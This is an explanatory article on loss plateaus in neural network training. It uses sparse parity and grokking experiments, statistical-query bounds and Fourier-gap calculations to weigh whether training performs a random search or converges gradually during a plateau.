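# Hidden progress during loss plateaus in neural network training: random search or gradual convergence

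## What is a loss plateau, and what are the two accounts of it?

A loss plateau is a long stretch in the training of a neural network during which its measured error barely changes. Many plateaus last thousands of steps and then end abruptly, with the error falling almost to zero in a comparatively short time. The phenomenon predates the current wave of deep learning, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) cites a study of it from 1995. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network during a plateau. One account is that training searches more or less at random until it finds a solution. The other is that training moves steadily toward a solution from early on, but this progress doesn't show up in the usual measurements of error.

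### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output for any given input, such as a string of bits or a pair of numbers to add. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, averaged over many examples. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can stay the same while the loss improves, because an output can move closer to the correct answer without getting close enough to count as right.

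Training begins from random weights (the initialisation) and changes them in small steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and a small step against those slopes lowers the loss. Averaging over every possible example would give the population gradient, but that is usually far too expensive. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, instead draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient on the batch alone, takes a step and draws another batch. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In words, the update rule is

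new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × (gradient averaged over the batch)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

Each training step has a systematic part, called the drift, which consists of the population gradient plus the pull of weight decay. The rest of the step is noise that depends on which examples happened to land in the batch. The two accounts of plateaus disagree about whether the drift moves the weights toward the solution during a plateau. The random search account holds that it doesn't and that the weights wander, while the gradual convergence account holds that the weights are already approaching the solution.

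Experimenters usually have a limited number of examples. They train the network on some of them, the training data, and keep the rest as test data. A large network can memorise its training data, so experimenters need the test data to tell whether it has learned the rule behind the examples.

### A plateau before fitting

A standard example is the sparse parity task, which *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes as a puzzle about switches. A light bulb is connected to a panel of n switches, but only k of them affect it, and flipping any one of those k always toggles the bulb. The learner sees random settings of the whole panel, along with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches matter. If the switch positions and the bulb's state are written as +1 or −1, the bulb's state is the product of the k relevant bits.

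With 50 switches and 3 that matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. Finding the right one is hard because a guess with two of the three switches right agrees with the bulb exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task and drew a fresh batch of examples at every step. The networks had no fixed set of examples to memorise, so training loss and test loss measured the same thing. For most of a typical run the error stayed near 50 per cent, the level of random guessing, and then it fell quickly to zero.

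A plateau can also occur after the network is already doing better than pure guessing. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to read sixteen numbers and output the sums of neighbouring pairs, modulo 17. Here too, every batch was new. The first output is a copy of the first input, and the network got it right early. The overall loss then stayed high and nearly flat until the network suddenly learned the remaining outputs.

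### A plateau after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on a random half of the table of division modulo 97, with each number presented as a meaningless symbol. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They named this late rise grokking.

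Accuracy on the unseen half was nearly flat for those first 100,000 steps, but the loss on it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall. So "plateau" here refers to the long period when training loss is near zero and test loss is still high, even if not flat.

The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found this on another task, composing permutations of five objects. Near the lower limit (25 to 30 per cent of the table), removing another 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together.

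The same task, sparse parity, can produce both kinds of plateau, depending on how the experimenter supplies the examples. When Barak and colleagues replaced the endless stream of examples with a small fixed set, the networks first memorised the set and generalised later.

### Why the two kinds need separate treatment

Before the network fits the training data, the training loss is high and can still fall, but the gradient is small. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) defines the plateau phenomenon by a gradient that stays close to zero for a long period before it suddenly grows. A small nonzero gradient still has a direction, and one can calculate or measure whether it points toward the solution.

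After a network memorises its training data, its training loss can barely fall any further. A network with more weights than it needs can fit the data in infinitely many ways, and these weight settings form the zero-loss set. Some of them generalise, but most do not. They all have the same training loss, and its gradient is zero across the set, so if the weights keep changing, something else must be moving them. Weight decay is an obvious candidate. Batch noise is another, but only while the training loss is small but not zero, because the gradient on every batch also vanishes where the network fits every example exactly.

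The original grokking result complicates this picture because Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for the division run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The most likely explanation is that training loss can keep falling after training accuracy is perfect. Gning and Dohmatob analyse a simple model in which training accuracy becomes high early while training loss still has some way to fall, and they prove that test accuracy can then rise very late, even without weight decay.

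### Random search, stated so that it can fail

In the random-search account of parity learning, as Barak and colleagues describe it, SGD "stumbles in the dark". The phrase covers two different processes, which lead to different predictions.

The simpler process is guessing. If each training step amounted to trying one of the 19,600 triples at random, a run would take 19,600 steps on average. The most likely step for it to succeed on would be the first, and nearly one run in ten would finish within a tenth of the average time. Ten independent runs in parallel would find the answer ten times sooner on average. A run that had failed for 10,000 steps would be no closer to success than one that had just started, so nobody could forecast the end of the plateau by inspecting the weights.

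The other process is wandering, which is what people usually have in mind for grokking. In the essay *Grokking Grokking* (2022), Millidge proposed that after memorisation the weights diffuse across the zero-loss set until they happen to reach a region that generalises, though he called this mostly speculative intuition. Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) also models the process as Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid. A random walk has to cover the ground between its starting point and its goal, so very early finishes may be rare, and ten walks in parallel need not reach the goal ten times as fast. A lack of lucky early runs is therefore evidence against guessing but tells us little about wandering. A better test for wandering is how far the weights move over time. In a free random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number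 of steps, so going twice as far takes four times as many steps. The movement should also have no preferred direction, and two runs from the same initialisation should drift apart once they receive different batches.

### Gradual convergence, stated so that it can fail

If training converges gradually, the average step during the plateau points partly toward the eventual solution, so the distance covered in that direction grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Runs finish at similar times because they have similar distances to cover, and training extra copies makes the first finish only modestly earlier. Runs that share an initialisation finish at similar times even on different batches, because the noise largely averages out.

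Gradual convergence does not require the loss to move early. Suppose a useful feature of the network starts at a strength of one thousandth and doubles every 1,000 steps. It needs about 10,000 steps to reach full strength, and it grows from an eighth of full strength to all of it in the last 3,000. The feature doubles at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only the network's output would see a long plateau and then a sudden jump.

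The account requires something inside the network to change before the loss does. Barak and colleagues call a measure of this a progress measure, which they define as a single number, computed from the state of training (chiefly the weights), that predicts the time to success. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) added that the number should vary more smoothly than performance and have a causal link to the jump. Gopalani and Hu's experiment gives an example. A transformer's attention scores set how much each position in a sequence draws on each other position, and for the sums of neighbours it is known in advance which pairs of positions matter. The share of all attention on those pairs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely decreasing.

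### Positions in between

A steady drift can be hard to tell from a random walk if the noise is large. After T steps, a drift of size c per step moves the weights a distance of cT, while noise of size σ per step scatters them by about σ√T. The two are equal when T = (σ/c)². If the noise in a single step is a hundred times the drift, the path looks like a random walk for roughly the first 10,000 steps, and after that the drift dominates. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same run if one examined a short piece of the plateau and the other examined all of it.

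*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) divides training into a search phase and a descent phase. At the start, the weights have a correlation with the answer of only about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions, so with 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01. The search phase lasts until this correlation is no longer negligible, and the descent afterwards is quick. Despite its name, the search phase is a drift toward the answer rather than a random search. The proof shows that the correlation grows during this phase much as it would under the population gradient alone.

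Edelman and colleagues give chance a larger role. In a wide network, some hidden units happen to start with weights that make the relevant switches easier to pick out. They compare these units to winning lottery tickets, and they treat width as a form of parallel search because a network with more units is more likely to contain some of them. Luck at initialisation can therefore make a run faster, but these units still have to learn gradually by following the gradient.

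### What "simple solution" means

Gradual convergence is usually said to lead toward a simple solution, but "simple" has at least four meanings in this literature. In sparse parity, a simple solution depends on few inputs, such as 3 out of 50. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that adds numbers modulo 113 and represents them as waves. There, a simple solution uses few frequencies, and the network ends up using five of the 56 available.

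In other work, simplicity means small weights. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay, training after memorisation amounts to minimising the overall size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, reach a similar result, with a slow drift that begins after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should roughly double the wait.

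The remaining meaning is low rank. The rank of a table of weights is the number of independent directions in it, and a table has low rank when combinations of a few patterns can reproduce all of it. In the addition network, the table that leads to the 113 possible answers has a rank of about 10 because the network uses only five frequencies, each contributing one sine and one cosine.

The four meanings of "simple" do not always coincide. Gning and Dohmatob cite Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who show that a shrinking weight norm is not a universal sign of generalisation. Power and colleagues had already found that weight decay toward the initial weights helped almost as much as the usual decay toward zero, and concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. With four meanings to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find some sense in which a trained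 network became simpler. Testing the gradual account therefore requires fixing the meaning of "simple" before looking at the run.

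## Do training times look like those of a random search?

A random search produces a recognizable pattern of running times, so researchers can test for one without inspecting the network's weights. They train the same network many times, record when each run succeeds, and compare the times with what guessing would produce. Barak and colleagues did this for sparse parity, training about 100 million models. Their results rule out guessing. The evidence against wandering is less direct, and the most striking result, a histogram of a million runs, is not enough on its own to rule it out.

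### Why sparse parity is the test case

In sparse parity, the label is the product of k of the n input bits, and the learner has to find out which k. Every setting of the n bits is equally likely.

A nearly correct guess still has zero correlation with the label. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The correlation is the average of the guess times the label. Bits 1 and 2 appear twice in that product, and a bit times itself is always 1, so only the product of bits 3 and 4 remains. This is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to zero. The same happens with every wrong guess, whatever its size, because at least one bit always fails to cancel.

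Someone who swaps one bit at a time and checks the accuracy therefore can't tell whether they are getting closer to the answer. If any learning task requires a blind search, this one should.

The difficulty is the computation needed to find the right triple, not a shortage of data. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, each example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so after 20 examples there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any wrong triple still fits them all.

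### Three yardsticks

How long should a search take? The answer depends on what it searches through.

| Number of bits n | Subsets of 2 bits | Subsets of 3 bits | Subsets of 4 bits | 2 to the power n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 | about 1 billion |

The slowest method is a blind search over weights, which draws complete settings of the network at random until one works. Barak and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised network almost never resembles a sparse parity, because the n − k irrelevant bits have nearly all the influence on its output. The chance of a resemblance shrinks exponentially with n, so the search time grows exponentially with n, even if only two bits matter. (The last column of the table shows this kind of growth and is not an exact forecast, since the base of the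 exponential could be smaller than 2.)

A search over subsets is much faster. It tries sets of k positions, and there are "n choose k" of them, which grows like n^k when k is fixed. But it requires knowing that only small sets are worth trying.

The remaining yardstick is a lower limit that applies to a whole class of learning methods. It comes from the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data. A learner in this model never sees individual examples. It can only query the average, over all possible examples, of a function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1. The answer may be off by up to τ, called the tolerance, in whatever way hinders the learner most.

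Suppose a learner queries the correlation between the label and some function g of the input. If the label is a particular parity, the exact answer is the Fourier coefficient of g at that parity, which measures how strongly the parity contributes to g. The squares of g's Fourier coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a coefficient larger than the tolerance τ. For every other parity, zero is an acceptable answer, so an answer of zero rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 100 candidates per query, so 19,600 triples take at least 196 queries. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order n^k. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this calculation as the intuition behind the theorem, whose full proof also covers queries that aren't simple correlations.

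Gradient descent fits the model fairly well, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples. A training step on a network with r weights asks r queries at once, and a batch of B examples answers them with an error of roughly 1/√B. Edelman and colleagues turned this into a condition on training. If

(r × T) / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (n choose k),

where T is the number of steps, then for at least one parity, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps carry no information about which bits matter. Their version allows worst-case errors of size τ in the gradient. A learner can satisfy the demand with more weights, more steps, more precise gradients or more luck, and all four count toward the same total.

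This bound constrains how the total computation must grow as n increases, but it places little restriction on the length of any one run on a small problem. For example, a network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden units has 5,000 weights in its first layer alone. At a tolerance of 0.1, the left side of the condition is already at least 500,000 after one step, while the right side is 9,800.

Gradient training can reach that growth rate. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns the task with on the order of n^k total queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network's width depends on k but not on n. However, trying every subset in turn also takes about n^k queries, so a training time near the statistical-query bound is not evidence against such a search.

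The bound also doesn't apply to every algorithm. With bits written as 0 and 1 and added modulo 2, a parity is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, finds the relevant bits from about n clean examples in about n³ operations. For this reason, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) uses parity to separate statistical queries from learning with individual examples. Ordinary elimination fails when some labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49 per cent of the labels at random and their networks still learned, so it is very unlikely that the networks were solving equations this way. Even with noisy labels, some algorithms need less than n^k time. *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again* (2020) cites one by Valiant that takes about n^(0.8k).

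### The experiments

Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which only k mattered, with k set to 2, 3 or 4. Six configurations were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, using either the ReLU activation (which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero) or the k-th power of the input. Eight used unusual activations, such as a sine wave or a zigzag, that let a single unit represent a parity. The last multiplied k linear functions together. The batch size ranged from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two. With three ways of drawing the initial weights and three loss functions, there were 13,365 combinations in total.

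Each combination got 25 trials at each of four learning rates. A trial succeeded if the network classified all 8,192 examples in a test batch correctly within 100,000 steps, and a combination passed if at least 20 per cent of its trials succeeded at one or more learning rates. All 13,365 combinations passed. Transformers and two-layer networks of the smallest possible width, tested separately, were less robust and needed batches of at least 16.

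The standard for success was lenient, requiring only five successes in 25 at the best of four learning rates, with a generous limit of 100,000 steps. A program that guessed one random subset per step would find the right 4 bits out of 30 within that limit in about 97 per cent of runs. A blind search with a one-in-a-billion chance per step would succeed in about one run in 10,000. The networks' success is therefore strong evidence against a blind search over weights, but it doesn't count against the possibility that they were guessing subsets.

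### Run times that depend on k

The growth of the running times is more informative. In finer-grained experiments, with up to 8 relevant bits and 1,000 runs per setting, the median time on small problems grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k. Barak and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain by random search. A search over weights should take exponentially long in n whatever k is, while a search over subsets would have to favour small subsets, and nothing about the initial weights favours them.

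The argument is clearest for ReLU networks and sine-wave units, because several of the other designs had k built in, through a k-th power, a zigzag with k segments or a product of k factors. A ReLU network with the same architecture, initialisation and training rule took longer to train when more bits mattered, even though k was not built into it.

On larger problems, however, when the learning rate was fixed, the running time grew as a higher power of n as n increased. For subset search with 3 relevant bits, the exponent instead falls slightly toward 3, with running time growing approximately as n^3.4 around n = 10 and n^3.03 around n = 100. Barak and colleagues count the rising exponent as evidence against random search. It is evidence against a search over subsets, but not against a blind search over weights, whose exponential running time would also outpace any fixed power of n. To explain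 the rise, the team hypothesizes that the weights move during training in a way that makes the gradient a poorer guide.

In networks with k-th-power activations, large widths and large batches, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. Random guessing can't produce this, because a wrong subset gives no partial credit. ReLU networks may not work the same way, but this result shows that gradient training on parity can make continuous progress, and that in some architectures the progress is visible in the error.

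### The missing early finishes

In a histogram of the running times of a million runs, some took far longer than usual, but none finished in significantly fewer steps than the median.

Guessing is a memoryless search, in which past failures don't change the odds of the next try, and it would have produced a very different histogram. By definition, half of the runs are still searching after one median time. After two, a quarter are, and after a fraction f of the median time, the share still searching is 2^(−f). The share that has finished by a tenth of the median is therefore

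1 − 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 per cent. In a million runs, about 67,000 should have finished that early. Even by a thousandth of the median time there should have been nearly 700. With expected numbers this large, bad luck cannot explain their absence.

Random walks are harder to rule out, and how often they finish early depends on the space they move in. The next table gives the share of runs that finish early for four idealised searches, calculated from standard formulas.

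| Type of search | Finished within a tenth of the median time | Expected number in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless guessing | 6.7% | 67,000 |
| Random walk on an open line to a fixed point | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| The same walk with a wall just behind the start | 0.056% | 560 |
| Random walk in three dimensions, from the centre of a sphere to its surface | 0.000014% | fewer than 1 |

On an open line, many walkers start in the wrong direction and finish very late. This raises the median, so a tenth of the median is a fairly long time and early finishes are more common. A wall behind the start keeps walkers from going far the wrong way, which makes early finishes rare. In three dimensions they almost never happen. The histogram therefore rules out memoryless guessing and the simplest random walk, but not every walk without a preferred direction.

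The mathematics of diffusion (the continuous version of a random walk) explains why. Lawley (2019), in *Universal formula for extreme first passage statistics of diffusion*, considered a large number N of independent walkers starting at a distance L from a target, and proved that the fastest arrives after an average time of about

L² / (4D ln N),

where D measures how vigorously the walkers spread. Drift does not appear in the formula. When N is large enough, the fastest walker is one that noise happened to carry almost straight to the target, and a steady push toward the target or away from it makes no difference to the leading term. So the earliest finishers are a poor place to look for drift, even in principle. Typical runs are more useful.

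### Same starting weights, different data

In another experiment, Barak and colleagues started several runs from the same initial weights but gave each its own random batches. These runs had similar loss curves and finishing times. Runs from different initial weights finished at much more varied times.

If the noise in the batches drove the search, sharing the initial weights shouldn't have made training times much more similar. In a memoryless search, a run at the 75th percentile takes nearly five times as long as one at the 25th. For a random walk on an unbounded line, the ratio is 13, even though every walker starts from the same place. The experiment is therefore relevant to random walks as well as memoryless searches.

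It also rules out an explanation that the histogram leaves open. A network might find the right subset by luck and then need several thousand steps to build a working solution from it. No run would then finish very early, even if the first part were entirely random. But runs that saw different batches would still find the subset at different times, so their finishing times would spread out too.

The reported test used batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 0.01. Gradient noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it would have been about 11 times larger with single examples. The networks also learned with single examples, but with more outliers. The close agreement between runs is therefore good evidence against random search at moderate batch sizes, but weaker evidence at the smallest ones. Training also still involves chance, because the initial weights are random.

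### Wider networks

If each hidden unit ran its own random search, a wider network should finish in proportionally fewer steps. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 unit to 3 million on problems where 3 of 30, 40 or 50 bits mattered, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With 40 bits there are 9,880 possible triples, so a network with a million units has about 100 units per triple, and a parallel search should finish almost immediately.

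No such speed-up appeared. Running times levelled off at large widths, and extra units mainly reduced the number of exceptionally slow runs. Barak and colleagues conclude that training on parity is a sequential process, in which each step builds on the last.

That conclusion is sound against guessing, but a crowd of random walkers also gains little from its size. According to Lawley's formula, the fastest time depends on the logarithm of the number of walkers, so going from a thousand to a million only halves it. The formula is approximate even for enormous crowds, and in one worked example the error was still tens of per cent with ten billion walkers. A levelling-off in running times is hard to tell apart from such a slow decline. Hidden units aren't independent searchers in any case, since they contribute to one output and train on one loss. (The picture of width as parallel search in Edelman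 and colleagues comes from training on a limited set of examples, whereas these networks had an endless supply.)

### Could the weights still be wandering?

A random walk would also have trouble reaching a small target. A walk from the centre of a sphere passes the early-finish test because every direction leads to the surface, but not every direction leads to a solution in sparse parity. In the runs that Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss began to improve only once the weights on the relevant bits exceeded those on all the irrelevant ones.

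If a single unit's 50 input weights all wander in the same way, with no bias toward the three that matter, the chance that those three are the largest at any given moment is 1 in 19,600. If the weights can wander without limit, they drift ever further apart and change places less and less often, so those three may not become the largest in any reasonable time. If something such as weight decay limits their size, the weights keep changing places at a steady rate, and each new ordering amounts to a fresh guess. The search is then close to memoryless again, so about 6.7 per cent of runs should finish within a tenth of the median time, which did not happen in the million runs.

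This reasoning simplifies a real network, where many units interact and the noise changes as the weights do. But it limits the kind of random walk that could fit the data. The walk would have to be biased toward the relevant bits before the loss visibly changes, and a random walk consistently biased in this way has a drift.

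## How can the gradient point at the answer while the loss stays flat?

If the weights drift toward the relevant bits before the loss moves, the drift must come from the gradient. The gradient can point toward those bits even though a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts no better than chance, because a unit in a neural network is not a guessed subset. Barak and colleagues calculated the gradient at the very start of training and found that it is slightly larger on the relevant bits than on the rest. They also analysed a simpler network in which the relevant weights grow throughout training while the error stays close to 50 per cent until almost the end.

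### The gradient of a single unit

Suppose a network has one ReLU unit, which takes a weighted sum of the n input bits and outputs 0 if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If every weight starts at 1 and n is odd, the unit is active exactly when most of the bits are +1. The loss is the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output, averaged over all inputs.

One such unit can't compute a parity. But its gradient can still reveal which bits matter, for the following reasons.

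1. A small increase in weight i changes the output in proportion to the bit xᵢ when the unit is active, and not at all otherwise. The gradient for weight i is therefore minus the average of label × xᵢ × gate, where the gate is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.
2. The label is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is one of them, it appears twice in label × xᵢ and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the result is a product of k + 1 bits.
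3. The average of the gate times a product of bits is, by definition, a Fourier coefficient of the gate. Its order is the number of bits in the product, so the order is k − 1 for a relevant bit and k + 1 for an irrelevant one.
4. The gate equals one half plus half of the majority function, which is +1 when most of the bits are +1 and −1 when most are −1. The constant drops out of the average, so each entry of the gradient is minus one half of a Fourier coefficient of majority.

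Majority is weakly correlated with the products of many sets of bits, though it has no special relationship with any particular set. A single bit agrees with the majority more often than not. The product of a longer list of bits is much less correlated with it, at least until the list includes about half of all the bits. This is why the gradient gives partial credit where a guessed subset gets none.

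The coefficients have an exact formula. They are zero for products of an even number of bits. For an odd number j, the size is

[((n − 1)/2 choose (j − 1)/2) / (n − 1 choose j − 1)] × (n − 1 choose (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1),

and the sign alternates, starting with plus at j = 1. It follows that the gradient on a relevant bit is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as on an irrelevant one. The ratio is above 1 as long as fewer than about half of the bits matter.

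Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at the relevant set if every coefficient for the set with one bit removed is at least γ larger in size than every coefficient for the set with one bit added. Estimating each entry of the gradient to within γ/2 is then enough to identify the relevant bits, which are exactly those with the k largest entries.

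With five bits, of which bits 1 and 2 are relevant, the gradient can be checked by hand. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have a positive majority: ten with three +1s, five with four, and one with five. The gradient for weight 1 depends on the sum of bit 2 over these 16 inputs. The three groups contribute 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 6. Dividing by 32 and reversing the sign gives a gradient of −0.1875. The gradient for weight 3, which is irrelevant, depends in the same way on the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. The groups contribute −2, −1 and +1, for a total of −2, so the gradient is +0.0625. A step against the gradient raises the two relevant weights and lowers each of the other three by a third as much.

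When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so both coefficients are zero. A single unit of this kind would therefore learn nothing from a parity of three bits. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the sum that determines whether the unit is active fixes this. With seven bits, three of them relevant, and a bias that activates the unit only when at least five bits are +1, the same kind of count gives a gradient of −0.039 on relevant bits and +0.023 on the others. Barak and colleagues report that some of their network designs fail for odd k without a bias.

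### How faint the signal is

With 51 bits, of which 4 matter, the formula gives a gradient of about +0.00115 on the relevant bits and −0.00007 on the rest. The signs are the reverse of those in the five-bit example, so a step against the gradient lowers the relevant weights. The reversal makes no difference in a two-layer network, because the signs flip again for a unit with a negative output weight, and the relevant bits have gradients of larger magnitude in both cases.

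Training estimates these averages from batches of examples. A single example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to an entry of the gradient, and it contributes 0 half the time, so the standard deviation is about 0.7. Averaging over a batch of 128 examples reduces the noise to about 0.06, which is still 55 times the signal. If the weights stayed fixed while the gradients accumulated, the total signal on a relevant weight would equal the accumulated noise after 55² steps, or about 3,000.

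That comes to about 380,000 examples just for the signal to equal the noise in one entry. Telling 4 relevant bits from 47 irrelevant ones takes more. The usual rule of thumb, one over the square of the gap, gives about 870,000, and with ten million examples the signal would be five times the noise. In general, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows like n^(k−1). With four relevant bits, doubling the input length multiplies that number by eight.

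The gradient is therefore no shortcut, since a program could check all 249,900 ways to choose 4 bits out of 51 against the same few dozen examples. But averaging half of the necessary gradients already gives an estimate that leans toward the right bits, while a search that hasn't yet succeeded gives no such estimate at its halfway point.

These figures depend on starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, though random signs change only the signs of the coefficients. Ordinary networks start from weights of varying size, for which no such formula exists. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps for 15-bit inputs by averaging over every possible input. With random weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, the gap was often comparable to that of majority. They used a looser definition of the gap, which guarantees only that one relevant bit stands out, not all k. They also followed a single unit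 with a sine-wave activation, whose gap started somewhat smaller than that of majority and grew during training. This conflicts with their suggestion that the gradient becomes a poorer guide as the weights move, but that suggestion concerned longer inputs, for which averaging over every input is impossible.

The result doesn't depend on the hard on-off switch of a ReLU either. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves a version for a unit whose gate is a smooth bump. A single evaluation of one unit's population gradient is enough to identify any parity of k bits if the gap is more than twice the error in each entry. The paper also shows that greater width can make up for lower precision. With on the order of n^(k−1) units, the allowed error stays constant as the input gets longer.

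### Why the error stays flat anyway

A faint signal explains why learning is slow, but not why the error would barely fall if the relevant weights were growing steadily. Barak and colleagues studied this with an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet, in which they could follow the weights exactly.

The disjoint-PolyNet divides the input into k blocks of equal length, with exactly one relevant bit in each. It takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the k sums together. With correlation loss, the population gradient on a relevant weight is minus the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. The architecture makes the population gradient zero on every irrelevant weight, so there is no Fourier gap to estimate.

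Now let every weight start at 1 and let training proceed by gradient flow, the limit of very small steps with no sampling noise. All the relevant weights share one value v, which obeys

v′ = v^(k−1),

where v′ is the rate at which v grows. For k = 4 the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t). It becomes infinite at t = ½, and the error reaches zero by then. The share of the total time that has passed when v reaches a given value is 1 − 1/v².

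The error depends on v in a different way. Suppose each block has 100 bits. The sum for a block is v times the relevant bit, plus or minus 1 for each of the 99 irrelevant bits. Those 99 terms usually add up to something around 10 in size. When their total is smaller than v, the sign of the block matches the relevant bit. When it is larger, the sign is a coin flip. If p is the probability that the total is smaller than v, the chance of error for the whole network is

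½ − ½ × p⁴,

because a coin flip in any one of the four blocks makes the whole product a coin flip. At the start p is about 0.08, and its fourth power is about 0.00004. The next table follows the calculation through to the end, using a bell-curve approximation for p.

| Share of total time elapsed | Relevant weight v | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.49998 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.4997 |
| 89% | 3 | 0.498 |
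| 96% | 5 | 0.489 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.39 |
| 99.5% | 14 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.003 |

The plateau has two causes. Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the others, so growth is slow while they are all small and very fast once they are large. The error also depends on the fourth power of p, so tripling the relevant weights barely changes it while they are well below 10. Nothing in this process is random after the start, and the weights always move in the right direction, so a long plateau that ends suddenly is not evidence of a random search.

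Barak and colleagues turned the example into a theorem for k of 3 or more. The share of training left after the error drops below 49 per cent shrinks like m^(1−k/2), where m is the length of a block. With four blocks of 100 bits, the error stays above 49 per cent for 96 per cent of training, and with blocks of 1,000 bits for 99.6 per cent. The theorem also covers starting weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, as long as the product of the relevant weights starts out positive, which happens half the time. If all weights start at +1 or −1 and the product is negative, the relevant weights shrink together toward zero and gradient flow stalls.

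The theorem is about the error, not the loss. The correlation loss in this network equals −v⁴, so it falls from −1 to −81 in the first 89 per cent of the time. But the output on a single example is typically around 10,000 in size, so the loss measured on a batch of 128 examples would have noise of about 1,000, and someone watching the training curve would not notice the change.

### What the proofs cover

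The calculations so far assume either that the weights are fixed at their starting values or that training has no noise. A proof that real training succeeds must account for random batches, and the existing proofs do so under conditions quite different from those in the experiments.

Barak and colleagues proved that SGD on ordinary two-layer ReLU networks learns a parity of k out of n input bits when k is even and n is odd and large compared with k⁴. The width must be of order 2^k, up to smaller factors, and does not depend on n. All first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, and the units come in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network's initial output is exactly zero. The batch size must be of order n^k, which for n = 51 and k = 4 is nearly 7 million examples per step, before constants and logarithms. The networks in the experiments learned with batches of 1 to 1,024.

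The theorem also uses an unusual training schedule. Weight decay in the first step is so strong that it erases the original weights and leaves only the gradient. The remaining steps freeze the first layer and train only the output weights, which is a much easier problem. At this batch size, the relevant bits emerge in a single step. The theorem therefore confirms that the gradient contains the answer and that a network can use it, but it doesn't cover training in which thousands of small steps gradually amplify the signal.

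The theorem for the disjoint-PolyNet comes closer to that. It covers SGD with any batch size, including one, starting from weights of +1 or −1 with the product of the relevant weights positive. The learning rate adapts to the size of the weights and is small enough that, with high probability, the accumulated noise never moves any weight by more than ½. Over the same period, the drift moves the relevant weights far enough to outweigh the irrelevant ones. This is the clearest case of gradual convergence, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps while the noise largely cancels.

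However, the guaranteed running time is very loose. It grows like (3m)^(2k−1) for k blocks of length m. With four blocks of 100 bits, that is more than 10^17 steps, while there are only 10^8 ways to choose one bit from each block. The bound alone would not distinguish SGD from an extremely slow search, but the argument in the proof shows that there is a drift.

Barak and colleagues mostly ran experiments with small batches and standard starting weights in an ordinary network, but they left the theory for that case open. A proof would have to show that the order k − 1 Fourier coefficients of majority-like functions with unequal weights are large enough, and there are few tools for proving that a Fourier coefficient is not too small.

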